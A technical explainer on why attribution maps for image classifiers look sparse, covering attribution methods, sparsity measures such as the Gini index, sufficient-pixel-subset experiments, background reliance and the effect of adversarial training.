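# Why attribution maps for image models are often sparse, and how to tell real concentration from an artifact of the method

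## What an attribution map measures and what makes it sparse

An attribution map scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to one output of a model. The model is usually an image classifier, a network that takes in an image and returns a number for each class, such as "dog" or "stop sign". The map divides the credit for one of those numbers across the image and is drawn as a heatmap over it. Developers use such maps to debug networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) also suggested, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that doctors could use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its recommendation.

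Many of these maps are sparse, with large scores in a few spots and scores near zero across the rest of the image. The model may have relied only on those spots, but the way the map was made can also produce this pattern. Whoever draws the map has to choose what stands in for missing content, how to estimate the contributions and which colours to print, and any of those choices can darken the background. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a way to test attribution methods. No empirical test they could think of could separate artifacts of altering the image, faults in the model and faults in the method.

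An attribution map gives a score to each region of an image. A region can be a single pixel, a square patch, or a superpixel (a group of similar adjacent pixels). Pixels give the finest map, but a 224 × 224 colour image has more than 150,000 input values (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). The target score, f(x), is the model output being explained for an image x. It is usually the logit of one class, which is that class's score before softmax turns all the class scores into probabilities.

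An ordinary classifier can't accept an image with a region missing, so measuring what a region contributes requires replacing its content with a baseline, x′, such as black, the mean colour, a blur or pieces of other images. A mask specifies which regions keep their content and which show the baseline. If N is the set of all d regions and v(S) is the target score when only the regions in S keep their content, then v(N) is the ordinary score f(x), and v(∅) is the baseline's score f(x′). The attribution φᵢ of region i is positive if the region raised the target score and negative if it lowered it.

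### Five families of method

Methods differ in how they compute φᵢ from the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the main ones in a common notation, which makes the differences easier to see.

Occlusion is the plainest:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Occlusion measures a region's contribution as the model's score with the region minus its score without it. The classic version slides a grey square across the image and records the change in score at each position. It tests each region only with every other region still present.

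Integrated gradients starts from the gradient, the rate at which the target score changes as one input value changes. The gradient at the image itself can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, though the input plainly made the difference between 0 and 1. Their remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline:

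φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients gradually changes a baseline image x′ into the actual image x, averages the gradient of the model's score f with respect to each input along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the input's value. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. An input that already equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, as black pixels do under a black baseline.

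Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S with i) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i. The result is the average change in the target score from adding region i, taken over all the orders in which the regions could be added one at a time. Completeness holds here too. Exact computation requires 2ᵈ masked images, which is 65,536 for sixteen regions and generally infeasible beyond about twenty, so in practice people sample.

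Linear surrogates, of which LIME is the best known, treat the model as a black box. They choose a function g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps region i and 0 otherwise, so as to minimise

Σ π(z) · (v(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the sampled masks, and v(z) is the target score under mask z. The method scores many masked copies of the image, fits a linear model to those scores, and uses its coefficients as attributions. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. An ℓ1 penalty (lasso) sets small coefficients to exactly zero. With one specific choice of weights and no penalty, the regression returns the Shapley values.

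Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse feature maps Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. For a position u,

φ(u) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ(u)), with αₖ the average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps, weighting each by how strongly the target score responds to it, then applies a ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Software then stretches the coarse grid to the size of the image.

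The same dark patch therefore has a different meaning in each family:

| Family | Do attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′)? | What a zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Not in general | Replacing this region alone, with all others intact, leaves the score where it was |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | The input equals its baseline, or the gradients along the path are zero or cancel |
| Shapley values | Yes | The region's effects average to zero over all orders |
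| Linear surrogate | Not in general | The fitted linear model gives the region no weight |
| Grad-CAM | No | The weighted feature maps sum to zero, or to something negative |

We should therefore expect the families to disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that disagreement is evidence about the model only if the two methods share their baseline and other settings. That seems right, and the baseline matters for agreement too, since two maps may be dark in the same place just because they share one.

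### Three claims that one picture can suggest

Someone who looks at a few bright spots on a dark ground may have any of these in mind:

- The map is concentrated. It has a few large numbers and many small ones. This is a statement about a list of d numbers, and one can check it without touching the model.
- Most single removals do little. Take most of the regions, replace any one of them with a given baseline, and the target score hardly moves. This is a statement about d masked images.
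- The model has sparse dependence. Its score changes little when someone varies everything outside a few regions, one region at a time or all together. This covers an enormous number of images, nearly all of which nobody has tried.

Sparse dependence is what people usually want to know about. Neither a concentrated map nor a string of harmless single removals establishes it.

A concentrated map can give zero attribution to an input that the output depends on. An example that Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare methods can also show this. Let the target score be the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both and an actual input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the whole path from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the entire score to x₁ and none to x₂. Yet setting x₂ to zero drops the score from 1 to 0.

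The same happens if the function has sixteen inputs, one per region, with one at 1 and the other fifteen at 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the attribution to a single region, which is the most concentrated map possible, yet blanking any of the other fifteen also reduces the score to 0. For the same model, image and baseline, occlusion would give every region an attribution of 1 and Shapley values would give every region 1/16, so both maps would be flat.

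Changing the baseline can also make an attribution sparser, even with the same method. Sarpong and Commey take the product x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ because x₁ now equals its baseline value, although the model still depends on both inputs as much as before.

Even if removing any single region barely changes the score, the model may still rely on many regions, because small contributions add up. Suppose a score of 1 depends equally on a thousand regions, each adding 0.001. Removing any one of them lowers the score by 0.1%, which would not be visible on a heatmap next to a region that contributes more. Removing all but ten lowers the score to 0.01.

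Redundancy, where several regions carry the same evidence, makes this worse. Suppose an image has sixteen regions and the score is the number of intact regions divided by eight, capped at 1. Removing any one region, or even any eight, leaves the score at 1, so the occlusion map is blank. But any three regions on their own bring the score only to 0.375, so the model can't be said to rely on any small group. Abhishek and Kamath repeat a general warning about perturbation methods that applies here. The results hold for the exact subset and modification tested, and are not guaranteed to carry over to others.

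A flat map also doesn't show that a model uses the whole image. Suppose the score is the largest of sixteen region values, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. If any one region keeps its value, the score stays at 1 whatever values between 0 and 1 the others take. This is a very strong form of sparse dependence, yet Shapley values give each region 1/16 of the credit.

These are toy functions, and no trained classifier computes a minimum over sixteen patches. The examples show whether the inference is valid, but not how often it goes wrong on real networks. Measuring that requires experiments that remove many regions at once.

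### Putting a number on concentration

"A few large numbers" is a vague description of sparsity, so we need a measure and an example to test it on. Suppose an image is divided into a 4 × 4 grid, and the attributions are 6, 2 and −1 for three of the regions and 0.05 for each of the other thirteen. The heatmap would look very sparse, because each of those thirteen regions has less than 1% of the brightest region's value.

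The most common summary is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Take absolute values, sort them from smallest to largest as a₁ to a_d, and call their total A. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (aₖ / A) · (d − k + ½) / d

The index is 0 when all regions have equal magnitudes. When one of d regions has the entire total, it is 1 − 1/d, which is close to 1 if there are many regions. In the example it is 0.81. If a fraction p of the regions shared the total equally and the rest had zero, the index would be 1 − p, so 0.81 corresponds to an equal split among 19% of the regions, or about three out of sixteen.

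In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six properties that a good measure should have. For instance, shifting value from a large coefficient to a small one should lower the measure, and rescaling all the coefficients should not change it. Only the Gini index had all six properties.

Two simpler measures are also useful. The share of the top k regions is the sum of the k largest absolute attributions divided by the absolute total. In the example, the top three account for 9 of 9.65, or 93%. The ratio of maximum to mean is the largest absolute attribution divided by the average one, here 6 / 0.603, or 9.9. This ratio ranges from 1, for a flat map, to d.

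All of them depend on how finely someone cut up the image, and they do so differently. The table takes the same example and changes only the regions:

| Map | Regions | Gini index | Top three | Maximum / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 16 | 0.81 | 93% | 9.9 |
| Sixteen blank regions added | 32 | 0.90 | 93% | 19.9 |
| Each region split into four equal parts | 64 | 0.81 | 47% | 9.9 |
| Each region split in four, all its value in one part | 64 | 0.95 | 93% | 39.8 |
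| Same top three, but 193 background regions of 0.05 | 196 | 0.47 | 48% | 63.1 |

As two of the six properties require, the Gini index stays the same when every value is duplicated exactly and rises when zeros are added. A real refinement falls between the two rows with 64 regions, because the evidence inside a patch is rarely spread evenly or confined to one corner. A pixel map therefore tends to have a higher Gini index than a patch map of the same prediction, and we can learn little about the model by comparing the two numbers. For the top-k share, k should be a fixed fraction of the regions rather than a fixed count. The ratio of maximum to mean is the least trustworthy of the three measures, since it is highest in the last row, where the other two show a large drop in concentration.

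Image datasets often contain large blank regions. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) notes that even an ordinary model can get a high Gini index on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black, because most of each image is black. The paper therefore reports differences between models on the same images rather than absolute values. This is good practice for other datasets too. If an object fills a tenth of the frame and a model uses all of its pixels equally and no others, the index is 0.90, but few people would say that the model relies on a few pixels.

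*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) reports two other measures. The first is the share of gradient components below a threshold, computed at several thresholds. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the threshold, as Hurley and Rickard complain, and multiplying all the logits by ten changes the result. The second is the Hoyer index, which compares the sum of the magnitudes with the square root of their summed squares. Rescaling doesn't change this index, but listing every value twice does. In the sixteen-region example, it falls from 0.83 to 0.76.

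*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gini index to score attribution maps for traffic-sign classifiers, and counts a high value as a merit because concentrated explanations are easier for people to understand. They may well be, but that doesn't show whether a map is faithful to the model, which the paper sensibly measures with a different test.

### What absolute values hide

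All these measures require the magnitudes of the attributions. The formula that Suwal and colleagues print has no absolute-value signs around the individual attributions. Applied literally to the signed numbers in the example, it gives 1.05, which is outside their stated range of 0 to 1, so presumably they take magnitudes first.

Taking magnitudes removes the distinction between evidence for the class and evidence against it. The map with 6, 2 and −1 has a net total of 7.65. Changing the 2 to −2 lowers the net total to 3.65 but does not change the Gini index, the top-three share or the ratio of maximum to mean.

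An attribution map also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a region's attribution is +1 in half the noisy copies of an image and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of absolute values is 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that in SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over such copies, the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values isn't the gradient of any smoothed version. Attributions can also cancel when pixels are grouped into patches. A patch with +3 in one half and −3 in the other sums to zero, so a region can look empty on a signed patch map even though it contains strong evidence.

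The thirteen quiet regions have 0.05 each, against 6 for the strongest region. Together they have 0.65, which is 8.5% of the net 7.65. The odds of one class against another depend on the difference between their logits. If the numbers are logits from a method with completeness, a loss of 0.65 with the other class's logit unchanged cuts those odds by almost half. When the other class's logit is less than 0.65 lower, the seemingly empty background accounts for more than the whole margin.

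A finer grid makes this worse. A 224 × 224 image cut into squares of 16 pixels has 196 regions, as in the last row of the table. Each background region still has 0.05 and would look just as dark as before. Their sum is 9.65 out of a net 16.65, so together they account for 58% of the score, though each looks negligible on its own. If the regions interact, deleting the whole background could change the score by more or less than these sums. Measuring that effect requires masking all of those regions at once and running the model again.

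## Evidence that a few regions can carry a prediction

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made some of the first occlusion maps of modern image classifiers. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of the correct class fell sharply when a grey square covered the dog's face. For most other positions of the square, the network still classified the image as "Pomeranian".

An occlusion map is made by covering one spot at a time, so it doesn't show whether the face alone would have been enough for the prediction. Testing that requires masking almost everything else at once.

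### Searching for pixels that suffice

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did this pixel by pixel. For each image they looked for a sufficient subset, a set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold when every other pixel takes the mean colour of the dataset. In symbols, they wanted a small set S with

f(x_S) ≥ τ

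Here x_S is the image with only the pixels in S intact, f is the probability of the class that the network predicted for the full image, and τ is the threshold. Nobody can check every possible set, so they used a procedure called backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the network's confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss does the least harm.
3. Repeat until the whole image is blank.
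4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ.

The procedure never revisits a pixel during removal, so it may miss a smaller sufficient subset. But step 4 confirms that the subset it returns reaches the threshold, so the smallest sufficient subset is no larger than that one.

This takes a lot of computing. Images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, have 1,024 pixels, so each image needs about half a million runs of the network. A 299 × 299 photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would need about four billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used a single gradient calculation to estimate the effect of masking each remaining pixel, masked 100 pixels at once, and then recalculated the gradient.

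On CIFAR-10 they tested three convolutional networks with a threshold of 99%. The average sufficient subset covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. These averages include only the images that a network already classified with 99% confidence, which were 78% to 90% of the test set. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Carter and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities to match the networks' real accuracy. The averages for the two residual networks rose only to 2.9% and 3.5%. (The third network's rose to 8.3%, but only 23 images still passed the threshold.)

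On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. This share varied widely between classes, from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds.

Carter and colleagues then kept a fixed share of each image, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, and measured accuracy. They also trained new networks from scratch on such images. The table gives accuracy in percent:

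| Network and share kept | Full images | Chosen pixels | Random pixels | Retrained on chosen pixels | Retrained on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

The first two rows show that a network can classify images from a small fraction of their pixels. With only 5% of the pixels, ResNet18 lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy, while the same number of random pixels left it at chance. The third row shows a weaker result. ResNet50 lost 31 points with 10% of the pixels, and its accuracy was still only 68.4% with 20%. The results vary a good deal even between two convolutional networks on the same dataset.

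### Whether the chosen pixels mean anything

Four people tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images from the chosen pixels. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People who see whole images get roughly 94% right. Carter and colleagues say a network overinterprets when it uses patterns that look like nonsense to us as strong evidence for a class.

The ImageNet subsets often lay entirely outside the object. The pixels traced the plate and the table around it for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light. Across 1,000 images, they were concentrated along the image borders.

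I would be cautious about the pixels near the image borders, because the faster search may have favoured them. When Carter and colleagues ran that search on CIFAR-10, it also chose pixels near the edges, whereas the original procedure had mostly chosen different pixels for the same networks. The exception was a band along the bottom edge for one network, which came from how the search broke ties. Carter and colleagues reply correctly that both sets of pixels suffice, but if two searches of one network can give such different locations, the locations reflect the search as much as the network.

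The retraining results are harder to interpret. Carter and colleagues take them as proof that the chosen pixels contain real statistical signals that hold across the dataset and for any architecture. A new ResNet18 trained and tested on only about fifty pixels per image did as well as one given full images, so those pixels must contain something it can learn.

However, the new network may have partly learned to infer the first network's prediction. Backward selection keeps pixels that support the class the first network predicted, so the selection itself can reveal that class. Carter and colleagues' results fit this explanation. ResNet20, a smaller network than ResNet18, reaches 92.5% accuracy on full images. When trained and tested on pixels selected using ResNet18, it reached 94.9%, almost exactly ResNet18's accuracy on the same pixels. ResNet18 fell from 95.2% to 92.5% when trained on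 pixels selected using ResNet20. In both cases, the accuracy closely matched that of the network used to select the pixels.

Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy after training on a random tenth of the pixels, only seven points less than on the chosen ones, even though a random choice of pixels cannot itself reveal the class. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so similar that a scattered tenth still gives a decent view of the whole scene, so 10% of the pixels can contain much more than 10% of the content.

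### One sufficient subset among many

ResNet18 classified the 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but other networks were much less accurate on them. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, got 25.8% of them right. VGG16 got 27.5% and ResNet20 got 29.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The four people in the human test scored 19.2%, not far behind these other networks, though they saw a different sample of images. The pixels seem to suit the one network that the search used and to provide little information to people or other networks.

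The experiment shows that, for a particular network, image and baseline, a small set of pixels can keep the prediction intact. This is much more than an occlusion map can show, but it doesn't establish sparse dependence, because Carter and colleagues filled the rest of the image only with the mean colour. They didn't paste the fifty pixels onto another photograph, and doing so might well have changed the prediction.

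Finding a small sufficient subset also doesn't show that the network ignores the other pixels. In the earlier example where the score was the largest of sixteen equal values, each region was sufficient by itself. Carter and colleagues' full algorithm handles such cases by masking each sufficient subset it finds and searching the remaining pixels for another, until the score on those pixels falls below the threshold. If an image has several separate sufficient subsets, its evidence is redundant, and a map that shows only one of them makes the evidence look sparser than it is.

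All three networks were on average slightly more confident on the 5% subsets than on the full images, by 0.035 in probability for ResNet20. The masked 95% of the pixels must therefore have been lowering the confidence, compared with the mean colour that replaced them.

A probability threshold can hide large effects of masking. Suppose a network gives a class 99.99% probability on the full image and 99% on the sufficient subset. Both predictions are very confident, but the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the class's probability divided by the total probability of all other classes) fall from 9.2 to 4.6. Measured in log-odds, masking everything outside the subset removed half of the evidence.

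### Newer masks and vision transformers

Most of Carter and colleagues' evidence comes from convolutional networks. They also ran their search on a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them, but published only a few example images. Work from 2026 tested transformers more thoroughly, although with other methods.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced a method called SEAMS. It doesn't remove pixels one by one. It gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent to minimise

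average of (g(x̃) − g(x))² + 2α

Here g is the output to preserve, such as the probability of one class, and α limits how much of the image the mask can keep. The composite x̃ has the original pixels where the mask is 1 and a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the image elsewhere. The first term penalizes any change in the output, averaged over random crops, rotations and colour shifts of the composite, and the second penalizes a large mask.

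On ten images, ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, needed a mask budget of only 1.5% to keep the class probability at 0.96 on average. Preserving the network's internal summary of the image took 11.3%, so the mask's sparsity depends partly on which output it must preserve.

These figures are for composites with a blurred background, and the choice of background affects them. With the smaller ViT-S/16, the average class probability was 0.93 when the masked area was blurred and 0.68 when it was plain grey. For a picture of a carousel, the probability was the same with either background. For a coucal, a kind of bird, it was 1.00 with the blur and 0.26 with grey. The pixels in the coucal mask weren't enough by themselves, and the network was also using the rough shapes and colours around them. Trędowicz and colleagues accept this and describe their masks as sufficient only together with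 the composite.

They also ran a larger test that kept 10% of the pixels and filled in the rest by interpolating between them, with some noise. This makes the image look more natural and the outline of the mask less likely to reveal the class. The average class probability was 74.2% for ViT-B/16 and 76.3% for DeiT-III-B/16, another transformer. The best of the nine other methods they tried reached 56.4% and 58.9%, respectively.

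A comparison with random pixels weakens those results. In a separate test on 100 images, ViT-S/16 kept 58.8% with the pixels SEAMS chose and 51.6% with the same number of randomly scattered pixels. It kept only 13.5% with a solid box of that size in the centre of the image. Scattered pixels do well because the interpolation can redraw most of the picture from them. The difference was larger for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, which kept 67.7% with SEAMS pixels and 43.9% with random ones. So SEAMS does find informative pixels, but most of the small transformer's score came from the interpolation.

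Masks made for ViT-S/16 kept 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where random pixels kept 43.9%. Masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 60.3% on ViT-S/16, where random pixels kept 51.6%. The advantage of a borrowed mask was therefore only nine or ten points, so these results conflict less than they seem to with the failure of Carter and colleagues' subsets to transfer.

The two networks' masks also lay in largely different places. Trędowicz and colleagues measured overlap as the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. For class probability, the overlap was about 0.6 between searches on one network from different random starts, but 0.13 between the two networks. If each network has its own sufficient subset, neither subset can be called the only part of the image that shows the class.

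Some of the SEAMS examples clearly show redundancy. In photographs with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few and leave the others dark. The dark strawberries look just like the bright ones, and a sensitivity-based map highlights all of them.

The pixels that best preserve a prediction aren't always the ones whose removal damages it most. On ViT-B/16, the top 10% of pixels ranked by SEAMS kept a class probability of 74.2%, against only 26.0% for LeGrad, another attribution method. But when Trędowicz and colleagues removed each method's top pixels first, the prediction collapsed faster with LeGrad's ranking. The area under the curve was 23.2 for LeGrad and 39.7 for SEAMS, where lower means faster. The pixels left after removing those SEAMS picked still contained substantial evidence for the prediction.

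*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives an even more extreme example, though from a single image. Its method, built mainly for language models, trains with a different random mask size at each step to learn one ranking of regions that should work at every size. The researchers tried it on ViT-B/16 with a photograph of a dog and a cat, which they split into 196 patches, replacing each masked patch with its own mean colour. Keeping the top 2%, about four patches, was enough to make "basenji", a breed of dog, the most probable class.

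This criterion is weaker than 99% confidence, since a class can be the most probable with a modest score. The masked patches also kept their average colours, so the network still received a coarse mosaic of the scene. The ranking came from training on this one image, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the result merely shows the algorithm works on vision transformers.

The 2026 results suggest that small sufficient subsets exist for transformers as well. Unlike the 2020 experiments, the two 2026 papers did not retrain networks on the chosen pixels or test people on them. The networks are also small, with under 90 million parameters, so the numbers may not apply to the vision components of today's largest systems.

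### When the background counts

In all of these experiments, a search chooses the pixels that best preserve the prediction. Another approach is to mark the object and the background in advance, damage each separately, and compare which damage weakens the prediction more.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They hired workers to trace the objects, then added random noise either to the object or to everything else, at seven strengths. To compare networks that tolerate noise differently, they defined relative foreground sensitivity:

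RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the gap is 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, and the RFS is 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

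On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background, but Moayeri and colleagues found the opposite surprisingly often, especially for ships and birds. Transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise got stronger. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to match related images, or images with captions, made networks relatively more sensitive to the background, and so did adversarial training for ResNets. Because a large background receives more noise in total, they also ran the analysis with the total held equal, and the results were similar.

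Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked at smaller regions. For each of 232 classes, they took the five most important features from a network's last hidden layer and showed workers the images that activated each feature most. The workers judged whether each feature belonged to the object itself, or to a separate object or the background. They placed 160 of the 1,160 features outside the object, and 93 of the classes had at least one such feature.

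Singla and Feizi then used the features' activation maps to add noise only to the parts of the images showing those features. For the class "drake", noise on any of the features outside the object cut ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the bird's features cut it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference overall between the accuracy drops from the two kinds of noise.

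That last result is less general than it appears, because the classes were mostly ones that networks found very easy or very hard, and the images were those that activated each feature most strongly. Strong background cues were therefore more likely to appear. Adding noise to a region also differs from removing it, because noise can add misleading patterns as well as hide useful ones. A drop in accuracy under noise therefore doesn't measure how much the region contributed relative to a baseline. Still, a drop of 40% makes it unlikely that the background contributed nothing.

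In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and swapped their backgrounds. Networks could classify many images from the background alone, and changing the background could make them misclassify an object they otherwise recognised.

These experiments don't rule out sparse dependence, because a network can rely on the background and still use only a small part of it, as Inception v3 seems to have done with the pizza's plate and table. They do count against the assumption that the evidence must be on the object rather than in the background. That assumption is least safe for classes that usually appear in the same setting, like ships on water.

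The rest of the image also matters when it contains a competing class. In the photograph that Arora and colleagues used, the logit was 8.14 for basenji and 7.59 for Siamese cat, and the cat's face and ears received the lowest scores. They were evidence against the dog, so drawing them as empty background would be wrong. Trędowicz and colleagues have a similar example, an ice-cream sundae to which ViT-S/16 gave a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The mask for ice cream keeps 1.6% of the image, on the white scoop, and leaves out the chocolate. But the class probabilities must sum to 1, so covering the chocolate should make "ice cream" more likely even if its own logit doesn't change.

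## How training changes the number of pixels a model relies on

Besides altering images with masking or noise, researchers can train two networks differently and compare their attribution maps for the same images, using the same attribution method and baseline. If one network's maps are more concentrated, the method alone can't explain the difference. The networks themselves must differ in some way, though not necessarily in how many pixels they rely on.

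Most of this work compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss L, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Adversarial training first alters each training image in the most damaging way allowed, then lowers the loss on the altered image. It minimises the average over the training images of

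max L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here y is the correct label, δ is the change to the image, and ε is the most any pixel value may change. All the pixels may change at once, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large effect on the output.

### Why weak features shrink

Chalasani and colleagues worked out what this does to a one-layer network, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. They took two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and a loss of the form g(−y Σ wᵢxᵢ), where g is convex and never decreases. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, has this form. The argument goes as follows:

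1. The most damaging alteration moves every input by the full ε against the correct class, so δᵢ = −y · sign(wᵢ) · ε.
2. Together these shifts lower the correct class's score by ε Σ |wᵢ|, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The loss becomes g(ε Σ |wᵢ| − y Σ wᵢxᵢ).
3. Each training step therefore changes wᵢ in proportion to y · xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ). The first term moves the weight towards agreement with the label, and the second pulls it towards zero.

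Let aᵢ be the average of y · xᵢ, after centring each input midway between its two class averages. This number measures how strongly the feature goes with the label. If the feature is independent of the others within each class, the average change in the size of a non-zero weight is at most

c · (sign(wᵢ) · aᵢ − ε)

where c is the average slope of the loss. Take ε = 0.1 and two features with small positive weights, one of strength 0.5 and the other of strength 0.05. Under ordinary training, where ε is zero, both weights grow. Under adversarial training the first still grows, since 0.5 − 0.1 is positive, but the second shrinks.

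The lasso penalizes the same sum of absolute weights, but adds it outside the loss, so the strength of the penalty stays constant throughout training. Here the sum is inside g, so with the logistic loss its effect weakens as the network learns to classify the images by a wide margin.

Integrated gradients then inherit the sparsity of the weights. For a one-layer network, Chalasani and colleagues showed that

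φᵢ = (f(x) − f(x′)) · wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

A pixel with a weight of zero gets an attribution of zero, and changing it cannot affect the output. In this case, the map is sparse because the model really does depend on few pixels.

The theorem covers only one-layer networks, and it describes the average effect of a single training step, not the final weights. Photographs also rarely meet the independence condition, because neighbouring pixels have similar values whatever the class.

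### Measurements on deep networks

Chalasani and colleagues then trained logistic regression models on two tables of data (mushrooms and emails) and deep convolutional networks on three sets of small images. They compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the increase in the Gini index of integrated gradients over an ordinarily trained model, with the loss of accuracy on unaltered data in brackets:

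| Dataset | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 (0.57%) | 0.022 (1.51%) |
| Mushroom | 0.06 (2.5%) | 0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.17 (0.9%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |

On the two tabular datasets, where the models have one layer, the ℓ1 penalty did almost as well as adversarial training, but it had very little effect on images. This is probably because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so setting one of them to zero doesn't disconnect any pixel. Chalasani and colleagues concluded that the sparse attributions of deep networks needn't come from sparse weights, which means their theorem doesn't explain their image results.

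A rougher argument does apply to deep networks. If ε is small, the worst alteration raises the loss by approximately

ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Adversarial training acts something like an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient at each training image. Such penalties often produce sparsity, though this doesn't prove that the gradient becomes sparse.

The gains on images are modest. If the attribution were split equally among the pixels that hold it, a gain of 0.081 would mean that the share of pixels holding it shrinks by about eight percentage points. But the alterations on CIFAR-10 were also tiny, at one brightness step out of 255.

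Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, allowed eight steps and found a much larger effect. They trained ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. Besides the index for single pixels, they computed a regional Gini index, which first adds up the attributions within blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and then measures how unequal the block totals are:

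| Attribution method | Pixels, standard | Pixels, adversarial | Blocks, standard | Blocks, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.633 | 0.936 | 0.285 | 0.382 |
| Input × gradient | 0.605 | 0.942 | 0.407 | 0.601 |
| GradShap | 0.610 | 0.947 | 0.413 | 0.633 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.941 | 0.502 | 0.594 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.933 | 0.328 | 0.565 |

For integrated gradients, the change from 0.633 to 0.936 is like going from attribution split equally among 37% of the pixels to attribution split equally among 6%. The regional index rose by only 0.097, about a third as much. So adversarial training reduced the number of bright pixels far more than the number of regions that contain them.

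The effect is weaker for smaller images. On CIFAR-100, the value for integrated gradients rose from 0.611 to 0.672. Chen and colleagues suggest that shrinking a photograph merges neighbouring pixels, which hides inequality between them. This fits their regional results, since adding up blocks of pixels hides inequality in much the same way.

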